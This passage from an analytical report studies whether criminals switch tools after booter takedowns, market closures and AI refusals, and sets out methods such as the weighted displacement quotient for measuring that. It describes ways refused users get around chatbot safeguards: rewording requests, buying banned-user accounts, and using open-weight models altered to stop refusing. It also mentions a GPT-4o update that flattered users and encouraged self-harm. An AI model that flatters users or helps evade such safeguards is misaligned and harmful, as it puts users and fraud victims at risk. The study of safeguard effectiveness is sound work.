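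In December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 more addresses. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) hosted the warning page shown at the seized addresses and logged its visitors. They combined these logs with estimates of visits to reopened booters, four sets of attack records, and messages from forums and chat channels.

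Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. Most customers did not follow them. The reopened sites looked almost the same but drew 80% to 90% fewer visits.

That figure greatly overstates the drop in harm, because customers found other suppliers. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave, recovered within about six weeks, and hardly fell after the second. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the recovery to a scattering of smaller services. The two big booters that survived both waves did about as much business as before, so checking only the largest remaining competitors would have missed the displacement.

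Measuring too early also exaggerates the effect. Twelve days after the December seizures, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)* estimated that business at the largest booters had fallen by about half.

Removing a community from a large platform had a longer effect. In October 2016 HackForums, a popular hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised, after an FBI agent called its owner. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues found that weekly attack counts stayed below the normal seasonal pattern for 13 weeks. Some users moved to a new forum, which had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018. Several later forums with the same name never became popular. The booters' advertising scattered across chat channels, leaving customers no central place to compare the services.

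The table sets these cases beside the dark-web markets described below.

| What closed | What fell | How long the fall lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums' booter section, October 2016 | Attacks worldwide | 13 weeks |
| 15 booter addresses, December 2018 | Attacks, by a third | At least 10 weeks |
| 49 booter addresses, December 2022 | Attacks, by 20% to 40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| 13 booter addresses, May 2023 | Almost nothing | No clear fall |
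| 24 dark-web markets, 2011 to 2019 | Total trade | 9 days on average, 3 at the median |

A 30% fall in attacks that lasts six weeks removes about 3.5% of a year's total. The 2018 operation seized fewer than a third as many addresses, but it cut attacks by a third for ten weeks, which removed about 6.4%. These estimates come from different studies, so they don't prove that takedowns are becoming less effective, but they do show that seizing more addresses did not guarantee a longer fall in attacks.

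The logs also give a rough idea of how many customers looked elsewhere. Vu and colleagues recorded about 653,000 internet addresses, 25% of which visited two or more seized booters. The share of customers who tried an alternative was probably higher, because the logs don't cover booters that the police left alone. The figure is also imprecise because it counts addresses rather than people. Most visitors seem to have been casual customers, since only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy that hides the user's address.

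Police tried to deter these customers as well as shut down their suppliers. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them, and visitors to seized sites went on to the fake ones about 7,300 times. In an earlier campaign, from December 2017 to June 2018, the agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling young people who searched for booters that attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. An AI company could put the same kind of warning in its refusals at almost no cost, and it would reach people as they decided what to try next.

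### Dark-web markets

Drug dealers and their regular customers have more reason to look for a new supplier than a teenager with a grudge does. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) tracked Bitcoin payments through 24 market closures. Police raids caused nine of them, and in another twelve the owners ran off with their customers' money.

Trade across all the markets recovered within nine days on average. Five days after a closure, 85% of the expected number of regular users were trading on another market. Two-thirds of those who moved chose the same one, usually the market with the most trade. This differs from what happened with booters, probably because buyers and sellers need to find each other, while a booter's customers can use it without anyone else.

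Users who moved had traded a median of $3,883, about ten times the $387 median for those who stopped. If a closure makes half of a market's users quit, and each of the others trades ten times as much as each quitter, the quitters account for only 9% of the trade. The share of people who give up after losing a supplier can therefore be much larger than the share of harm that goes with them. The ratio of ten is approximate because ElBahrawy and colleagues had to infer which Bitcoin addresses belonged to the same user, but the difference is too large for errors in that inference to explain all of it.

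Police once used this predictable movement as a trap. When the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, in July 2017, Dutch police had been secretly running a rival, Hansa, for about two weeks. Hansa's users increased eightfold immediately afterwards, according to the director of Europol (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2017). After Hansa closed too, the remaining traders gathered at Dream Market, which nearly doubled to almost 16,000 users over eight months, according to *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* (van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues).

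The Next Web (2017) reports that 54% of the sellers who moved to Dream Market from the closed markets kept their old usernames and encryption keys, since they would have lost their reputation under a new name. After the police revealed the trap, far more sellers arrived under new names. The operation did not stop sellers from moving, but it led more of them to give up their reputation when they did.

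Refused AI users should find it easier to move than either group did. Rival chatbots are legal and well known, and users don't have to trust a criminal to try one. They also keep access to the first model, which will still answer their next request.

### The routes open to a refused user

The table gives a rough cost for each route and summarises what is known about its use.

| Route | Main cost to the user | Known use |
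|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | Minutes, and the risk of losing the account | Common, though a given workaround seldom lasts |
| Open or buy another account | Minutes, or the price of a resold account | An active trade on criminal forums |
| Try another company's model | Minutes, sometimes a subscription | Several recorded offenders used more than one |
| Run an open-weight model | A powerful computer, time to set it up, often weaker results | More discussed on forums since late 2024 |
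| Buy a criminal chatbot | A fee, and the risk of paying for nothing | Much talk, little sign of successful use |
| Use older tools | The work that AI would have saved | Still normal among beginners in hacking |
| Give up | Whatever the offence would have brought in | Unrecorded |

Rewording the request is the easiest option, so people probably try it first. In the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues read, users had early success at getting around refusals but became frustrated after late 2024. They reported that new workarounds were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week.

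The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and someone who made only three attempts would get through 19% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures. Even so, refusals work better when the company also closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, because attackers then get fewer attempts.

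A banned user then needs a new account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts, and forum users asking for help evading chatbot bans as they used to with social media bans. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, a security company's review of several forums, also found stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale. Judging evasion by the size of this trade would overstate it, since many buyers had reached their usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account.

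Some offenders use several companies' models. The FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial AI services, and OpenAI has reported others who used different models for different parts of an operation. These cases don't show that a refusal made anyone switch, because honest programmers also use several models to get the best one for each task. The forum posts are better evidence of a motive for switching, since many users reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter safeguards than its American rivals.

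Chatbots made for criminals have been the most disappointing alternative. From 2023, sellers advertised WormGPT and similar products as AI without limits, and the press and security companies gave them a lot of attention. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access but no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully to learn hacking or write working tools. The apparent developers of one product, who later withdrew it, conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Sophos reported on ten such products in November 2023 but saw only three new ones in the following year. One had a broken download link, and a forum user dismissed another as no different from ordinary ChatGPT.

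These products had two weaknesses that will probably persist. Nobody in the criminal underground can afford to train a leading model, so sellers have to repackage somebody else's. Customers also have no remedy if the seller cheats them. A good private product could exist without appearing on a forum, but it too would have to rely on somebody else's model.

Many would-be hackers already prefer ready-made scripts to a chatbot's code, and they can use those scripts when a model refuses them. The refusal denies them the model's help, which may be small, but they can still commit the crime.

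Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals clearly help even when people can get around them fairly easily, because the added cost and trouble stop offenders from building anything large on a mainstream model. They cite the frustrated posts, and people paying for fake nudes that an unrestricted public tool would have let them make themselves.

The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion. Users of criminal chatbots met no refusals and still got little useful code, so the poor quality of the models available to them must explain part of AI's limited effect on hacking up to 2025. As those models improve, limiting that effect will depend more on refusals.

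### What a user gains by switching

Putting the same criminal requests to many models is a direct way to measure how useful the alternatives are to a user whom one model has refused. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested fourteen models on a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Two of the fourteen were open-weight models that had been altered so that they seldom refused.

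Each of the 1,674 conversations had twelve fixed requests, which took the crime from planning to expansion. That made 20,088 tests. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. Another AI model graded how ready each response was to use, on a scale from 1 to 6. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that needed more work 3, and material ready for use 4. A second scale measured how far the response went beyond what experts thought a web search would find.

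Most responses (88.5%) scored 1 or 2 for readiness, meaning they were of little use to a criminal. Across all models, 5.6% of responses scored 4 or more, compared with 22.5% for the two altered models. Because the overall figure includes the altered models, the rate for the others was below 5.6%.

The choice of model affected readiness more than anything else the researchers varied. On their statistical scale, the most and least helpful models were 4.8 points apart. Presenting the same request as innocent instead of openly criminal made a difference of 2.9 points, and the user's apparent skill only 0.35. A refused fraudster who wants finished material therefore gains more on average by switching models than by making the request look innocent.

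Someone refused by one model doesn't need a new or large model to replace it. The most helpful model for finished material was an altered version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. It averaged 3.26 on innocent-sounding requests, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a score a little above 3 still means a draft that needs work.

Mistral Medium, a mainstream commercial model with its safeguards intact, was the best source of information, averaging 3.11 on the second scale compared with 2.85 for the altered Llama. A fraudster who only wants information may therefore do better with another company's ordinary product than with an altered model.

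Safeguards also differed by crime. Models almost completely refused openly criminal requests about identity theft, which were the most technical, with an average readiness score of 1.17. The same requests averaged 1.89 when worded innocently. Wording mattered less for romance scams and impersonation, probably because a friendly message looks much the same whether or not the sender is honest.

The results show differences between models better than they show how much help real criminals get. The requests were fixed in advance, while a real user would respond to the model's answers, and the researchers tried only simple ways to get around the safeguards. They tested only text, although many reported AI frauds use fake pictures or video. The AI grader agreed with human experts on readiness somewhat less than the experts agreed with each other. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable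 ones may give better help when they don't refuse.

### Sexual images

A refusal matters most to someone with a passing wish and no skill, which describes many people who make sexual images of someone they know. In 2023, a fake nude cost $1 on hacking forums, so a refusal by a mainstream image generator added about a dollar to a determined user's costs. The user also had to find a forum, send a stranger a photograph of, say, a classmate, and trust the stranger to deliver.

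Those small obstacles seem to have held many people back. Paid services had existed for almost three years when X's image generator, Grok, began making such images for anyone who asked. Users then made so many that people called for the platform to be banned. If everyone who wanted such an image had already been buying one, a free tool would have changed much less.

By the same reasoning, the limits that X later put on Grok should have stopped a good part of this use, even though other tools remained. The forum data end before these events, so they don't show how many of Grok's users went elsewhere. In the next edition of the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that harms of this kind are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

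Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of made-to-order images as a rough measure of whether safeguards work. If mainstream tools become stricter, increased demand for the sellers' services should push the price up. But the price can fall for unrelated reasons, such as competition between sellers or cheaper computing, so a falling price would not prove that safeguards had failed.

Committed offenders have already switched to other models. By November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, altered open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. These offenders have a lasting motive and share altered models in their communities, so stricter rules at a mainstream company will have little effect on them.

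### How good the open-weight alternative is

An open-weight model is the only substitute that no company can later withdraw. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because copies were already on other people's computers.

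Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year in late 2025 and said it was shrinking. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

The lag between closed and open-weight models protects people only from crimes that need a leading model. A romance scammer needs fluent, patient messages, which small open-weight models could write years ago, so if a closed model refuses him, he only has to switch. A hacker looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software gains much more from the newest model. If closed models refuse him, he may have to wait months for an open-weight equivalent, which gives defenders time to repair the flaws first.

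Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A user refused by one model can therefore download an altered one without having the skill to make it. The number of altered models is weak evidence of how much misuse occurs, since some users may want them for fiction or research.

Forum users who switched to running models on their own computers in 2024 and 2025 complained that these models were slower, less capable and demanding on equipment. Criminologists would call this benign displacement, because the offence continues but with a worse tool. How long it stays benign depends on how fast open-weight models improve.

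Anyone can switch off an open-weight model's external filters and retrain it to stop refusing, so some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. This has greatly reduced what models know about dangerous biology, and Casper and colleagues describe one method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Removing data has also failed, as in one attempt with gpt-oss. It seems to work best when developers remove a whole technical field, which is hard to do for hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

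The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The removal reportedly lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

The removal roughly doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the model's 57.5-point improvement over its predecessor. The weights were released on 4 November, and by early December Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) showed Kimi leading the open-weight models on one independent index. A hacker refused by closed models now has a far better substitute than a few months earlier, despite a real effort to make it worse at hacking.

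A test score doesn't measure success against real targets, so the lost 9.5 points could matter more than they seem if they covered the hardest steps of an attack, or less if users can retrain the model to add the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider filtering more durable than trained refusals for whole fields of science, but leave open how well it works for hacking.

### Whether restriction backfires

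Some critics argue that pushing users away from supervised models does more harm than good. Gomes (2026) makes this case against limits on open-weight models in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and much of it applies to refusals too. Gomes expects that people with no supervised way to get a capability they want will turn to foreign providers, smuggled equipment and unmonitored tools. Authorities would then see less of how people use AI, while the danger might hardly fall. Offering supervised access alongside the restrictions would keep more users in view. Gomes prefers wide access to models, with checks built into the chips that run them.

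Gomes gives evidence that people get around restrictions on AI. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. But the smugglers stood to make a lot of money, and the employees mostly wanted to get their work done. Neither case shows what fraudsters do when an AI model refuses them, or how many people the restrictions stopped.

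The argument about visibility is stronger. OpenAI could describe the scam network in Cambodia only because its members used ChatGPT. If the model had refused them from the first day, they might have done the same translations on a model that nobody monitors, and investigators would not have had the records. Hughes and colleagues also point out that police can observe offenders on mainstream chatbots. Dutch police accepted this trade-off at Hansa, where they let crime continue for a month to identify the people committing it. An AI company that watches a fraudster without stopping him is also helping him, which is hard to justify unless somebody acts on what the company learns.

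The usual reply is that most people don't go to much trouble. The reopened booters lost most of their visitors, even though visitors only had to find a new web address, and forum users complained about workarounds that lasted less than a week. A safeguard may therefore stop the many people who would try only briefly, even if a determined person can get around it in an afternoon.

Both sides can be right about the users they have in mind, so the outcome depends on how much of the harm each group of users does. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people, of whom 700 give up and 300 move to a model that nobody monitors. Suppose also that, without refusals, each of the 700 would have done one unit of harm and each of the 300 would have done ten, in line with the ratio for trade on the dark-web markets. The total without refusals is then 700 + 3,000, or 3,700 units.

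| What happens to the 300 who move | Harm after refusals | Change |
|---|---|---|
| They do as much harm as before | 3,000 | −19% |
| A weaker model halves the harm they do | 1,500 | −59% |
| Nobody catches them, so they do 25% more harm | 3,750 | +1% |

In this example, refusals stop 70% of the people but only 19% of the harm, if those who move to another model do as much harm there as they would have done under supervision. If they do over about 23% more, refusals increase the total harm. That is unlikely when the other model is weaker, as the alternatives clearly were for hacking until 2025. They already worked well enough for writing scam messages, so the case for refusing scammers, rather than monitoring and reporting them, depends more on how many give up.

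## How to measure displacement after a countermeasure

When voice fraud at a bank falls after the bank installs a voice check, an evaluator still has to find out whether the fraud moved elsewhere and whether it would have fallen anyway. This requires figures from before and after the check for the bank, for the places the fraudsters would probably go next, and for something the check could not have affected. Choosing what to compare takes much longer than the arithmetic, and the evaluator should do it before the countermeasure starts.

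### Choices to make in advance

The evaluator begins by listing where blocked offenders are likely to go. For the voice check, the list might include other banks with telephone helplines, calls that persuade customers to pay, and the same bank's online chat. Some kind of crime is always rising somewhere, so an evaluator who looks for destinations afterwards will probably find one. Even if none of 20 possible destinations received displaced crime, testing each with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag at least one 64% of the time. Listing destinations early also leaves time to start collecting data.

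The next step is to choose three groups. A is the treated group, B is a neighbouring group that could receive displaced offending, and C is a control that neither the countermeasure nor the displaced offenders could affect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* sets three conditions for B. There must be a logical reason to expect offenders to go there, it must be of a suitable size, and it must not overlap with the other groups or with another prevention project. If B is too large, the displaced crimes are hard to detect among the other crimes there, and if it is too small, most of them occur outside it.

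The manual suggests trying more than one size for B. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, did this for rebuilt public housing in Milwaukee and Washington, with one ring reaching 1,000 feet from each site and a second covering the next 1,000 feet. For an AI safeguard, a narrow B might be the two most popular rival chatbots, and a wide B might be every model with available data.

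B can include places far from A if something links them to A. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Be alert to unexpected benefits* gives the example of thefts from cars in downtown Charlotte, North Carolina, where a railway line through several car parks made theft easier. A car park farther along the line therefore belongs in B with the adjacent ones, and the controls have to be away from the line. A shared money-laundering service or a popular forum tutorial could link online offences in the same way.

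The evaluator also has to choose a measure of harm, such as attempts, successful frauds or pounds lost, and the periods to compare. The periods before and after the countermeasure should cover the same months of the year, since fraud varies with the season. A long baseline is safer, because organisations tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month is usually better whatever they do.

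Evaluators often skip these preparations, so Bowers and colleagues could measure displacement in only 16 of their 44 policing studies. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a Minneapolis policing experiment as its example, argues that conventional studies detect displacement poorly, partly because researchers design them to show the main effect as clearly as possible.

### The weighted displacement quotient

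Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure they developed and used on British burglary schemes, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It is the change in B/C divided by the change in A/C. With 0 for the period before the countermeasure and 1 for the period after:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes the trend that all three groups share. The table gives an invented example.

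| Group | Incidents before | Incidents after | Ratio to C before | Ratio to C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (treated) | 200 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B (neighbouring) | 100 | 130 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| C (control) | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |

B's ratio rose by 0.03 and A's fell by 0.08, so the quotient is 0.03 ÷ −0.08, or −0.375. A had 80 fewer incidents and B had 30 more, so three more incidents appeared in B for every eight the countermeasure prevented in A. The net reduction was 50 incidents.

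| WDQ | Meaning, if A improved relative to C |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | B improved by more than A did |
| Between 0 and 1 | Benefits spread to B, but B improved by less than A |
| 0 | B followed the control's trend |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement cancelled part of the gain |
| −1 | Displacement cancelled the whole gain |
| Below −1 | B gained more incidents than A lost |

The table applies only if A improved. If A had risen from 200 to 220 and B from 100 to 110, with C unchanged, the quotient would be +0.5, which looks like a diffusion of benefits even though both groups got worse. If A had fallen only from 200 to 199 while B rose from 100 to 103, the quotient would be −3, a large figure from trivial changes. The evaluator should therefore calculate the change in A/C first. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises stopping there if A did no better than the control, because the countermeasure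 then prevented no misuse that could have been displaced.

The quotient gives the relative size of the displacement, but not the number of incidents prevented. For that, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* provides the total net effect:

Total net effect = (A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

Each bracket is the number of incidents expected from the control's trend minus the number that occurred. Multiplying the incidents prevented in A by 1 + WDQ gives the same answer. In the example, this is 80 × 0.625 = 50.

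The result depends heavily on the control. The next table keeps the counts for A and B and changes only C's final figure.

| C after | Prevented in A | Extra in B | WDQ | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 50 | −1.25 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 30 | −0.375 | 50 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 10 | −0.08 | 110 |

An evaluator who assumed no change in the underlying level of AI-enabled misuse would miss more than half of the countermeasure's benefit if misuse was growing by 20% everywhere. If it was falling by 20% everywhere, the evaluator would mistake a small failure for a success.

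A real project in Lancashire had a more favourable result. Police and their partners used measures such as better lighting, fencing and youth work in a deprived neighbourhood of mostly rented homes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE*, crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 nearby, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The total net effect was about 131 fewer crimes, 104 in the neighbourhood and 27 nearby. The manual gives a weighted displacement quotient of 0.411, but its own counts give 0.26, which means the nearby benefits added about a quarter to the direct effect. Calculating the net effect separately for the neighbourhood and the nearby area is a quick way to catch such errors.

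Evaluators can put rates into the quotient instead of counts, but this can mislead when A and B differ in size. If A has 10 million users and B has 100 million, with the same counts as in the first example, A's rate falls from 20 incidents per million users to 12, and B's rises from 1 to 1.3. With C unchanged, the quotient is now −0.0375, a tenth of the true figure, because B's 30 additional incidents are spread over ten times as many users as A has.

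Cahill describes the quotient as a descriptive measure that can indicate possible displacement but not its absolute size. It also does not include a margin of error. If incidents occur independently, the fall of 80 in A has a 95% range of about 41 to 119, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The net reduction of 50 has a range of about −3 to 103. An evaluator could be confident that the countermeasure worked where it applied, but not quite confident that it reduced the total. If incidents cluster, both ranges would be wider.

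### Weighting by harm

If each incident in B does three times the harm of one in A, the countermeasure prevents 80 units of harm in A but adds 90 in B. Total harm rises by 10 units even though there are 50 fewer incidents. The break-even harm ratio here is 80/30, or about 2.7.

For fraud, the natural weight is the money lost. For other offences, *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) mentions police cost estimates, public surveys of crime seriousness, and indices based on sentencing. One such index, the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, weights each offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines set as the starting point. Some new online offences have no guidelines yet, so the index's February 2026 update, described in *What is the crime harm index?*, gives those in the Online Safety Act 2023 the weights of similar offences. The weights for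 some of the offences closest to AI-enabled misuse are therefore provisional.

The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results. In the example, the countermeasure counts as a success at any weight below 2.7 and as a failure at any weight above it, so an evaluator who already knew the results could pick a weight that gave the conclusion they wanted.

Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance on the estimate. Wheeler's procedure is to estimate the change in each type of crime separately, multiply each estimate by its weight, and multiply its variance by the square of the weight. In the example, with a weight of three for B, this gives a loss of 10 units, with a 95% range from a loss of about 115 to a saving of about 95. The figures no longer show whether the countermeasure did good or harm. Readers also need the unweighted counts to apply their own weights.

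### Applying the method to AI

For a safeguard, A is the misuse seen on the safeguarded model, B is the same misuse on substitutes, and C is a kind of offence that the safeguard doesn't affect. The table lists possible groups for two safeguards and a protection.

| Countermeasure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot blocks requests for malware | Malware requests on that chatbot | Malware requests on rival chatbots and open-weight models | Requests for fake product reviews |
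| One image generator stops undressing real people | Such images made with that generator | Such images from other tools, and fake nudes sold on forums | Forged receipts made with AI |
| One bank installs a voice check | Voice fraud at that bank | Voice fraud at other banks, and calls that persuade customers to pay | Fraud in shops with stolen cards |

No control is perfect. Fake reviews are a reasonable control for malware because they also become more common as more people use AI, and few hackers would start writing reviews after an AI refused to help with malware. Phishing emails would follow the trend in malware more closely, but a blocked hacker might well turn to phishing. As a control for voice-cloning scams, stolen-card fraud has so little to do with AI that blocked callers would not move to it, but for the same reason it may not reflect a general rise in voice cloning.

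A developer cannot calculate the quotient alone, because it sees only its own users. It can count the 80 incidents that disappeared from A, but without figures for B, it cannot distinguish a quotient of 0 from one of −1. For open-weight models, even the substitute's developer lacks the figures and cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Other organisations hold some of the missing data.

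| Who holds the data | What they could supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI developers | Monthly counts of the same misuse, and the dates when they changed their detection | Companies define and detect misuse differently |
| Banks | Losses by method, by the identity check that failed and by where the money went | They seldom know whether a fraudster used AI |
| Police | Victims' complaints, and the AI tools found on seized devices | Cases are slow, and caught offenders may be untypical |
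| Researchers who study forums | Prices of fake images and chatbot accounts, and posts about switching tools | People may talk about a tool without using it |

Developers would need to agree on what counts as one incident. If one company counts each malware request and another counts each banned account, a hacker who moves from the first to the second could lower the first company's total by 50 and raise the second's by only one. A neutral body could collect monthly totals under one definition without seeing any conversations.

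Following individual offenders would provide stronger evidence than comparing totals. Developers could exchange scrambled versions of the phone numbers or payment cards on banned accounts and count how many reappeared at another company within a month. They would need a comparison group, such as users who left without being banned, because many people have accounts with several companies anyway. This method would miss anyone who changed both card and phone number, and it would require strict limits to protect people banned by mistake.

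Another approach is to measure harm to victims, whichever tool the offender used. This counts a victim's loss even if the fraudster switched to a model that nobody monitors. But the effect of one developer's safeguard may be too small to detect. The FBI receives roughly 22,000 AI-linked complaints a year, and chance alone would typically change that count by about 200 from one year to the next. If a safeguard prevented 200 complaints, the national total would not distinguish its effect from chance.

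### Difference-in-differences and staggered rollouts

Difference-in-differences uses subtraction instead of the quotient's ratios. If incidents fall from 200 to 120 in the treated group and rise from 210 to 230 in a control group of similar size, the estimated effect is −80 − 20 = −100, or 100 fewer incidents. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same number without the countermeasure. Researchers can test this with figures from before the countermeasure. If the treated group grew from 160 to 180 to 200, a control that grew from 170 to 190 to 210 supports the assumption, but one that grew from 50 to 100 to 210 does not.

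The neighbouring group then needs a control of its own. If B rises from 100 to 130 while B's control rises from 90 to 100, the displaced part is 20 incidents and the net reduction is 80. Wheeler and Jerry Ratcliffe based a test, the weighted displacement difference, on this calculation. Its margin of error is easy to calculate because the test doesn't divide by a number that may be close to zero. With these eight counts, the 95% range is about 13 to 147 fewer incidents. But the controls have to be similar in size to the groups they are compared with, which the quotient doesn't require.

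A company that introduces a safeguard in stages can use the places that don't have it yet as controls, as the LoJack researchers did with American cities. The table shows made-up monthly incidents for an AI company that has introduced a safeguard first in Canada and then in Australia, but not yet in Ireland.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (safeguard from February) | 100 | 60 | 66 |
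| Australia (safeguard from March) | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Ireland (no safeguard yet) | 80 | 80 | 88 |

Canada's incidents fall by 40% in February while the other two countries stay level. In March, Ireland's rise by 10%, so Australia's expected number is 55. Its actual number is 33, which is also 40% lower. One outside event could explain a drop in February, but it is unlikely to explain two equal drops in different countries a month apart. If the blocked users moved to a rival chatbot, misuse there should rise among Canadians in February and among Australians in March. The company would need the rival's figures by country to check this.

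Companies tend to introduce a safeguard first where misuse is worst. Those places differ from the rest, so a random order is better. Staggering by country can also mislead. If Canada has the safeguard and Ireland doesn't yet, a Canadian can use software to appear to be in Ireland, which would raise Ireland's figures and make the safeguard seem more effective than it is. Introducing the safeguard for randomly chosen accounts would help show whether refused users reword their requests or leave, but not where they go.

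### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In a natural experiment, an outside event decides who is treated. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

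The loss of access to Fable 5 was close to an ideal test of whether people switch models, because users lost access regardless of what they had been doing with the model, and the change was later reversed. If people who misused Fable 5 moved to other models, misuse of those models should have jumped around 12 June and dropped back after 1 July.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) applied this reasoning to legitimate programming, comparing people who had lost Fable 5 with other users of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. For something else to explain the result, it would have had to affect only Fable 5 users, start on 12 June and end on 1 July. The researchers excluded the weekend after Fable 5 was withdrawn and the day it returned, because work submitted just after a switch might have been written before it. They also describe their result as the overall effect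 of losing Fable 5, since speed and usage limits may have changed along with the model.

A study of misuse could copy the design, with hacking on Fable 5 as A, hacking on other leading models as B, and a simpler offence such as romance fraud as C. One difficulty is that misuse is harder for researchers to count than programming, because programmers submit much of their work in public, while only the AI companies see most misuse. Anthropic's announcements about the withdrawal contain no counts of misuse before, during or after it.

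The before period is also only three days long, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. If Anthropic had detected 30 hacking incidents in that time, the best forecast for the next 19 days would be 190, but chance alone could put the actual number anywhere from about 120 to 260. New users also experiment more than established ones, so the forecast itself could be badly wrong.

The substitutes for Fable 5 changed at the same time. The Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, an open model, one day after Fable 5 was withdrawn (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). A rise in misuse of GLM-5.2 in late June might have come from displaced Fable 5 users or from people who would have tried the new model anyway. A fall after 1 July, once Fable 5 was back, would be better evidence of displacement. But Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier that passed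 blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so some requests would have moved between models without any user deciding to switch.

Honest users had to move too, so a rival would have to count incidents of misuse rather than rely on misuse per conversation. If the withdrawal raised the rival's total traffic by 20% and its misuse by 10%, misuse per conversation would have fallen by about 8% even though misuse had grown.

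There may have been little misuse to displace, because Anthropic had given Fable 5 unusually strong safeguards. Anthropic also reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws as in the demonstration that led to the order. That would make those models close substitutes for the task, although Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it was arguing that the order was unjustified. Even a perfect study of June 2026 would probably overstate how many refused users switch to another model, because someone whom Fable 5 refused could reword the request and try again, which was no longer possible after the model was withdrawn.

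### Errors that change the answer

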